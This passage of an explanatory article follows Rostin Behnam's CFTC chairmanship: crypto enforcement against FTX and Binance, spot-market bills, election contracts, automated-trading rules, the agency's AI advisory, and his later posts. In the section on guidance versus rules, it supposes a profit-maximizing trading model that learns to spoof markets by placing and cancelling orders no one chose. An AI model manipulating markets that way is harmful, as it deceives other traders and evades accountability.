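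He argued mainly by comparing companies within the FTX group. LedgerX, which had to follow CFTC rules, had kept its customers' property separate and could still return it, while the exchanges outside the CFTC's supervision could not. This is good evidence that segregation rules help, though it comes from one small firm, and MF Global had lost customers' money in 2011 despite being fully registered. The bill would also have had limited reach. It would have covered FTX's American exchange, but most of the missing money belonged to customers of the larger exchange, which operated from the Bahamas and officially did not accept Americans.

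The CFTC sued Bankman-Fried, FTX and Alameda on December 13, 2022, alleging a fraud that cost customers more than $8 billion. In August 2024 a court ordered FTX and Alameda to pay $12.7 billion, with $8.7 billion in restitution and $4 billion in disgorgement, the surrender of unlawful gains. That money was to come out of the bankruptcy, so the order added little to what customers could recover. The Stabenow-Boozman bill never reached a committee vote and expired when that Congress ended in January 2023.

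### Binance and the House bill of 2024

The CFTC's largest settlement with a crypto company still in business was with Binance, the world's biggest crypto exchange. In March 2023 the agency sued Binance and its founder, Changpeng Zhao, for offering derivatives to Americans without registering. According to the complaint, Binance had told valuable American customers how to disguise their location. In November 2023 Binance agreed to pay the CFTC $2.7 billion, half of it a penalty and half disgorgement, and Zhao agreed to pay $150 million. Binance's settlement with the CFTC was part of a wider one of about $4.3 billion that included the Justice Department and the Treasury.

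Binance, like BitMEX, was a derivatives case that the CFTC won under existing law. It is therefore weak evidence that the agency needed new powers, though it helped Behnam answer the charge of light regulation. The agency's workload is better evidence, because 47 of the 96 enforcement actions it brought in the fiscal year to September 2023 involved digital assets, even though it did not supervise the spot market.

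The House came closest to granting Behnam's request on May 22, 2024, when it passed the Financial Innovation and Technology for the 21st Century Act by 279 votes to 136, with 71 Democrats in favour. The bill sought to divide authority between the SEC and the CFTC according to who controls a blockchain. If a start-up sold tokens to pay for building a network, the SEC would oversee them while buyers depended on the start-up's work. Once the network was running and nobody controlled it or held 20% or more of the tokens, the CFTC would take over supervision of trading in them. Gensler opposed the bill, arguing that it would weaken investor protections and create new regulatory gaps. The Senate did not vote on it before Behnam left the agency.

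### Election betting and other event contracts

Behnam was much less eager to police elections. An event contract pays a fixed sum if something happens, so a contract that pays $1 if a party wins the House and trades at 40 cents implies a chance of about 40%. Dodd-Frank lets the CFTC ban such contracts if they involve gaming, war, terrorism, assassination or illegal activity and are contrary to the public interest. The commission used this power in September 2023 to block Kalshi, a registered exchange, from listing contracts on which party would control Congress, and Kalshi sued. In May 2024 the commission voted three to two to propose a rule that would have barred all contracts on elections, sports and awards. Behnam argued that allowing election contracts would turn the CFTC into an election cop, which it had neither the mandate nor the expertise to be. He worried that the agency would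 have to investigate false polls or rumours that moved prices. In September 2024 a federal judge ruled for Kalshi, finding that elections were neither gaming nor illegal activity, and in October an appeals court let trading begin while the case continued. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025, under Caroline Pham, and withdrew the proposed rule in February 2026, under Michael Selig.

### Spot-market authority in late 2026

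Congress has still not given the CFTC general authority over spot trading. The House passed a successor to the 2024 bill, the Clarity Act, in July 2025. On September 15, 2026, a Senate vote to advance it failed 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes it needed, with every Democrat and four Republicans opposed, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

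Selig responded by turning to the 28-day provision, and on October 5 the CFTC published a notice of its plan for a regulatory framework based on it, reprinted in Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Seeks Public Comment On Advanced Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The provision had been law throughout Behnam's chairmanship, and the CFTC had issued guidance in 2020 on what "actual delivery" meant for digital assets. According to the law firm Katten's *CFTC launches listed spot crypto trading initiative*, no registered exchange listed a contract under the provision in the next five years. Pham invited exchanges to do so in 2025, and the agency withdrew the 2020 guidance that December.

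The new plan depends on a broad reading of the word "offer", which another law firm, Morgan Lewis, describes in *CFTC Charts Federal Path for Retail Crypto Transactions and Cryptoasset Markets* (2026). On the CFTC's preliminary reading, if a customer turns down an exchange's offer of a loan and pays $1,000 in full for bitcoin, the offer alone can still bring the purchase under the provision. If the exchange then keeps the bitcoin as an entry on its own books, it may not have delivered it, and the trade would belong on a federally regulated market. Sending the bitcoin to the customer's own digital wallet within 28 days would normally count as delivery, and the sale would remain an ordinary spot trade.

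Behnam had asked Congress for something stronger than Selig's framework. The 2022 bill would have made registration compulsory, whereas an exchange could stay out of Selig's framework by not offering loans. The reading of "offer" behind the framework could also be challenged in court, and Law360's *CFTC Outlines Creative Path To Crypto Oversight* reported that experts expected the industry to applaud the plan and the states to scrutinize it. Selig calls the plan a "federal option" and has said he is "absolutely disappointed in Congress". Daodu (2026), in *CFTC Chairman Expresses Disappointment with Congress While Advancing Crypto Regulations*, pointed out that only a new law could make every exchange register.

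The October notice contains no rule text, and the CFTC is accepting comments until December 14, 2026. Selig expects some large derivatives exchanges to add spot crypto trading under the framework, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Says Major Derivatives Exchanges May Add Spot Crypto Trading* (2026).

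## Technology and artificial intelligence, departure in 2025 and later posts

### Rules for automated trading

Behnam mentioned automated trading only briefly at his 2017 hearing, but three years later he voted on how to regulate it. By then, more than 96% of trading on US futures exchanges went through electronic platforms. Giancarlo had estimated in 2017 that as much as 70% of trading in the regulated futures markets was automated.

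Two accidents had shown the risks of automated trading. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, stock index futures and many shares plunged and recovered within minutes. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC concluded that a program selling a large order without regard to price can set off extreme price moves, which other programs then make worse. In 2012 a coding error cost Knight Capital, a securities trading firm, more than $460 million.

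The CFTC responded in 2015 by proposing Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. It called for checks on orders before they reached the market, such as a cap on how many messages a program could send. Trading firms, their brokers and the exchange would each have run such checks, though a 2016 revision cut the three levels to two. Some trading firms would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time, and the agency could have obtained their source code without a subpoena. Much of the industry opposed the plan, according to *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

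On June 25, 2020, the commission voted three to two to withdraw Regulation AT and four to one to propose a replacement, the Electronic Trading Risk Principles. Behnam voted against both measures. The proposal would require exchanges to adopt rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, check orders before execution, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. In *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on Proposed Rules for Electronic Trading*, Berkovitz (2020) opposed the withdrawal but accepted the new proposal as a "limited step".

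Behnam (2020), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding Electronic Trading Risk Principles*, complained that the principles required nothing new of exchanges, because the commission believed exchanges already dealt with most of the risks. He also complained that the commission had left terms such as "market disruption" undefined, which gave later commissioners a "blank check" to read new duties into the text and punish exchanges for missing them. Vague drafting explains both complaints, because an undefined duty requires nothing of an exchange until the regulator decides what it means. Behnam had no objection to principles in general, but he thought that good ones should be clear enough to look a lot like rules.

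His example was the market in Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on dollar interest rates. Data traffic there reportedly rose tenfold in autumn 2019, and the exchange raised its penalties and disconnected repeat offenders. Behnam approved of the response but thought compulsory message limits could have prevented the episode.

The final rule, which the commission adopted in December, differed from the proposal by one word. Behnam (2020) dissented again, under the same title but with a better example. On April 20, 2020, the expiring US crude oil contract fell by more than $39 in twenty minutes and settled at minus $37.63 a barrel, its first price below zero. The fall triggered automatic controls of the kind Regulation AT would have required. Behnam reasonably wanted staff to find out how well they had worked before the commission settled on a rule. The case for blaming the crash on automated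 trading was weaker. Behnam himself pointed to a glut of oil and the collapse in demand during the pandemic, and acknowledged that investigators had not yet accounted for all the causes.

Behnam never revived Regulation AT as chairman, even after Democrats gained a majority on the commission in 2022.

### The agency's own data and AI

As chairman, Behnam put more effort into the CFTC's own technology. He described the work in "Not Flashy, but Foundational", a speech at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on November 16, 2023.

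Much of it concerned the swap records that Dodd-Frank had required firms to report. The CFTC at first gave firms considerable freedom in how they reported, and they failed to settle on common standards. Without such standards, a computer may treat one bank with three spellings of its name as three banks and understate how much the bank stands to lose. The agency therefore moved toward detailed rules, including a standard identification code for every firm. Behnam (2023), in *Keynote of Chairman Rostin Behnam at the 2023 U.S. Treasury Market Conference*, described this as a shift from a principles-based approach to a more rules-based one.

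He also gave an example of what the CFTC could learn from better records. Between March and September 2023, hedge funds and similar traders nearly tripled their net short position in two-year Treasury futures, from just under 500,000 contracts to nearly 1.4 million. A short position gains when prices fall, and the press had treated the increase as a warning sign. CFTC staff found that it came mostly from funds already in the market enlarging their positions, and less from newcomers. Behnam conceded that the data had limits, because many of the funds were also buying Treasury securities in a linked trade, and none of the several agencies overseeing that trade could see all of it.

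Behnam told the conference that the CFTC had already built and deployed AI and machine-learning algorithms. The law firm Orrick's *CFTC speech highlights new executives, dataset use, and AI Task Force* (2023) lists the data work that two new executives would oversee, including cleaning data, watching for pockets of stress and combating spoofing. Spoofers place orders they intend to cancel, to trick other traders about supply or demand.

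In the same speech Behnam announced a staff task force on AI to gather information from firms, technology suppliers and other regulators. The enforcement division had set up a separate group in June 2023 to deal with cybersecurity and violations involving new technology. On May 1, 2024, Behnam named Ted Kaouk, who ran the agency's Division of Data, as its first chief artificial intelligence officer.

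By January 2025, 300 of the agency's roughly 700 employees had taken a course in data science, programming or cloud tools within the past year. The agency had also moved its systems to the cloud, where staff could build shared dashboards to track risk at individual firms and trading across markets. In his farewell speech, Behnam did not say how many violations the new tools had helped find.

### From 20 questions to a staff advisory

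On January 25, 2024, CFTC staff asked the public for comment on AI in derivatives markets. The staff of the CFTC (2024) put 20 questions, beginning with how firms used AI and how much freedom they gave it to choose and place trades without a person's approval. Most of the others dealt with risks:

- Could firms explain what their models decided, especially when a model set another firm's margin?
- Did they rely on a small number of AI suppliers?
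- Were programmers guarding against harmful interactions between one AI system and another?
- Could AI put a firm's interests ahead of its customers', or carry old biases into new decisions?
- Would it make fraud and manipulation easier to commit, or harder to prosecute?

The CFTC (2024) docket lists 26 comments. Behnam said the comments would help the agency judge whether it needed new regulation or guidance, according to the law firm Steptoe's *CFTC Staff Issues Request for Comment on Artificial Intelligence Uses and Risks*.

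In the request, staff reasoned that AI changes how a firm carries out an activity but not the activity itself. This is the basis of technology-neutral regulation, in which a firm has the same duties whatever tool it uses. For example, a broker that must keep customers' money separate from its own breaks the rule if the money gets mixed up, whether a clerk or an AI system made the mistake. Regulators who take this approach do not have to define AI or rewrite their rules whenever it changes. A new tool could still cause a problem that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. Staff recognized this risk and wrote that the complexity and autonomy of some AI created "unique challenges".

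On May 2, 2024, the CFTC's Technology Advisory Committee, sponsored by Democratic commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero rather than Behnam, released its own report on AI. The committee made five recommendations, including a public round table and an industry-wide framework for managing AI risk, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *CFTC TAC Advances Recommendations to CFTC on Responsible AI in Financial Markets* (2024). The consultancy ML Strategies noted that the committee also favoured a binding rule based partly on voluntary AI guidelines from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to the CFTC minutes of that day's meeting, Republican commissioner Summer Mersinger urged the agency to regulate outcomes instead, because rules for particular technologies could overreach and would adapt poorly to change.

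The agency responded on December 5, 2024, with a staff advisory on how existing law applies to AI (CFTC, 2024). According to the advisory, an exchange that uses AI to look for abusive trading must still employ enough people to monitor the market and investigate. A clearinghouse remains responsible for an AI system it buys from a supplier. Exchanges and clearinghouses must notify the CFTC before making major changes to their automated systems. A fund manager who drafts customer statements with generative AI is responsible for any errors.

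The advisory created no new binding rules and gave only the views of the four staff divisions that issued it. Staff warned firms that it was "not a compliance checklist", but expected them to assess the risks of their AI and update their controls where necessary, and said AI might come up in routine examinations. Behnam (2024), in *Statement of Chairman Rostin Behnam on the Staff Advisory*, called the advisory "a measured first step" and an example of the CFTC's technology-neutral approach.

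### A margin model and a trading model

A swap dealer might use AI to set the initial margin, or collateral, on swaps that do not go through a clearinghouse. Under CFTC rules, the dealer's model must aim to cover its possible loss in 99 out of 100 ten-day periods. The dealer must get approval before using the model, include a period of financial stress in the model's data, and keep testing the results against real market moves.

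Suppose this standard requires $2 million in margin on a swap, but a new AI model trained mostly on data from calm markets calculates only $1.2 million. If the other party defaults after a $2 million loss, the dealer is $800,000 short. The dealer is still at fault because it ignored the requirement to use stress data, and proper testing should have exposed the error. Technology-neutral rules work well here. Staff used much the same example in the advisory and said that a dealer must still confirm that an AI margin system performs adequately.

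If ten dealers buy their models from the same supplier, all ten may demand more margin on the same day in a crisis, even if each model has passed its tests. Their customers would sell assets to raise cash, prices would fall further, and the dealers would demand still more margin, making the crisis worse while following the rules. Staff had asked about concentrated suppliers and interactions between AI systems in January, but the December advisory did not discuss either subject, nor did it discuss bias or unexplainable decisions. As defenders of technology neutrality could point out, the danger of shared models is older than AI, since many large dealers already use a standard industry margin model. That is a reason to write a rule about shared models of every kind, which the advisory could not do.

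Spoofing is even harder to prove, because its legal definition depends on intent. A trading model set to maximize profit might learn by trial and error to move prices in its favour by placing and cancelling large orders. If nobody at the firm chose that tactic or knew about it, the CFTC would struggle to prove an intent to cancel. It could accuse a registered firm of poor supervision instead, but many firms that trade only their own money do not have to register. Regulation AT would have brought some of them under the CFTC's oversight.

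### Guidance or binding rules

Behnam's own dissents contain a good argument that the advisory was too weak. In 2020 he had opposed principles that did little more than approve what exchanges were already doing. He also often said that principles work only if the regulator gives clear guidance, can measure compliance and is willing to punish violations. The advisory gave some guidance, but it did not require firms to report where they used AI or how often it failed, so the CFTC would have found compliance hard to measure.

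There are two good replies. The duties staff listed were already binding, so the CFTC could punish a firm for breaking them without a special rule on AI. It was also a poor time for anything more ambitious, because the advisory came a month after Donald Trump won the 2024 election and a new rule usually takes more than a year.

Behnam had also become more wary of writing rules. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. According to the transcript in the Brookings Institution's *Commodity Derivatives Regulation* (2025), Behnam said that the CFTC had rarely, if ever, relied on such deference, but he advised his successor to consider every rule in light of the decision because an agency could spend years on a rule and then lose it in court. His advice was about rules in general, but a rule on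 AI would face the same risk because the Commodity Exchange Act dates from 1936.

Other people worried about the burden on firms. A non-binding advisory can still create work, because a firm will want a good answer ready if an examiner asks about its AI. Within weeks, Gilman (2025) drew practical lessons from the advisory for firms' compliance programmes in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in CFTC-Regulated Markets*. The burden should be modest for a firm that already tests its systems. Smaller firms that buy AI from suppliers may find it harder, since they have to answer for software they may not be able to inspect.

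Under Michael Selig, the CFTC has continued to ask the industry for its views. In October 2026 Selig promised a "grounded" approach to agentic finance, in which AI agents trade or move money with little human direction. He said the agency would keep the risks in mind and invited firms to suggest how it should respond to AI in derivatives markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

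### Departure in early 2025

Behnam announced on January 7, 2025 that he would step down as chairman on January 20, the day of Trump's second inauguration, and leave the commission on February 7. He gave no reason in *Chairman Rostin Behnam Announces Departure from CFTC* (Behnam, 2025), but Lofchie observed in *CFTC Chair to Step Down* that people expected the heads of both the CFTC and the SEC to give up their posts for the new administration. Behnam's term as a commissioner ran until June 2026, so he could have stayed on in the minority.

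Behnam gave his farewell speech, *Keynote Address of Chairman Rostin Behnam* (Behnam, 2025), at the Brookings Institution in Washington on January 8. In early 2023 he had set the commission an agenda of about 30 rules and other policy matters, and he reported that it had completed roughly two-thirds. He also said that in the four fiscal years to September 2024 the CFTC filed 291 cases and imposed more than $7.5 billion in penalties. It also obtained orders for almost $17.5 billion in restitution and disgorgement, nearly three-quarters of it from the FTX judgment.

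Much of the speech was about how technology puts pressure on regulators. Phones had made trading easy for the general public, and Behnam complained of new companies with a "voracious desire to list contracts on anything and everything". His warning about the "gamification" of derivatives made a headline in the trade press (Rosenvinge, 2025, *Outgoing CFTC chair warns of ‘gamification’ of derivatives in final speech*). But he also said that nobody should mistake trading on a well-regulated exchange for gambling.

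He was clearer when the moderator, Aaron Klein, asked about a contract on the extradition of a man accused of killing an insurance executive. Behnam said event contracts could be useful, for example to a power company that needs to hedge against the weather, but some could give people bad incentives. He thought Congress, the executive branch and the public had to decide which ones belonged on regulated markets and which were gambling. He accepted the court ruling that allowed election contracts, although he still believed they were illegal.

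Behnam also said that a chairman has little time. He said he had been cautious throughout 2021 because he was only acting chairman and wanted the permanent job. He told his successor not to count on four years, since the first and last six months are largely lost and a crisis will take up part of the rest. He also promised to keep arguing for CFTC oversight of the spot market for digital assets after he left. Basar (2025) treated this pledge as the main news of the speech in *Behman to Continue to Advocate for CFTC to Regulate Cash Crypto*.

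Behnam remarked that it was natural to "leave some business unfinished for our successors". *Rostin Behnam’s unfinished business*, an article in the financial trade publication Risk.net, argued that his legacy might depend on how the next chairman handled that business, particularly crypto regulation and conflicts of interest. Such conflicts can arise when one company owns an exchange, its clearinghouse and a firm that trades there, because the exchange may favour that firm or police it less strictly. FTX had shown how much harm these conflicts could do, but there was still no general rule on them when Behnam left.

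His colleagues were warmer. In *Statement On The Departure Of CFTC Chairman Rostin Behnam* (2025), Pham, Johnson and colleagues called him a "staunch advocate" for the agency and its staff. Two of the four signatories were Republicans, though farewell statements are seldom critical.

### Georgetown, FINRA and Bloomberg

After leaving the CFTC, Behnam became a distinguished fellow at the Psaros Center for Financial Markets and Policy at Georgetown, his old university. He continued to take part in congressional discussions of digital assets in 2025 and joined a panel on prediction markets at a Georgetown conference in 2026.

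Behnam next joined the board of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit body that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. Georgetown's Psaros Center announced the appointment on January 12, 2026, in *Distinguished Fellow Rostin Behnam (C’00) Joins FINRA Board*. FINRA governors serve three-year terms, with a limit of two in a row. Behnam has one of the seats for members from outside the industry. FINRA also monitors the stock and options markets for manipulation, so the post is close to his earlier work.

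In February 2026 Bloomberg, the financial data and news company, hired Behnam as global head of public policy and corporate affairs. He leads its dealings with US lawmakers and regulators and works on financial regulation, data standards and new technology, according to InPublishing's *Bloomberg appoints Rostin Behnam*. Bloomberg runs a swap-trading platform registered with the CFTC, so Behnam now represents a company that his former agency regulates. He reports to Mary Schapiro, according to The DESK's *CFTC’s Behnam joins Bloomberg*. Schapiro chaired the CFTC in the 1990s and later led FINRA and the SEC.
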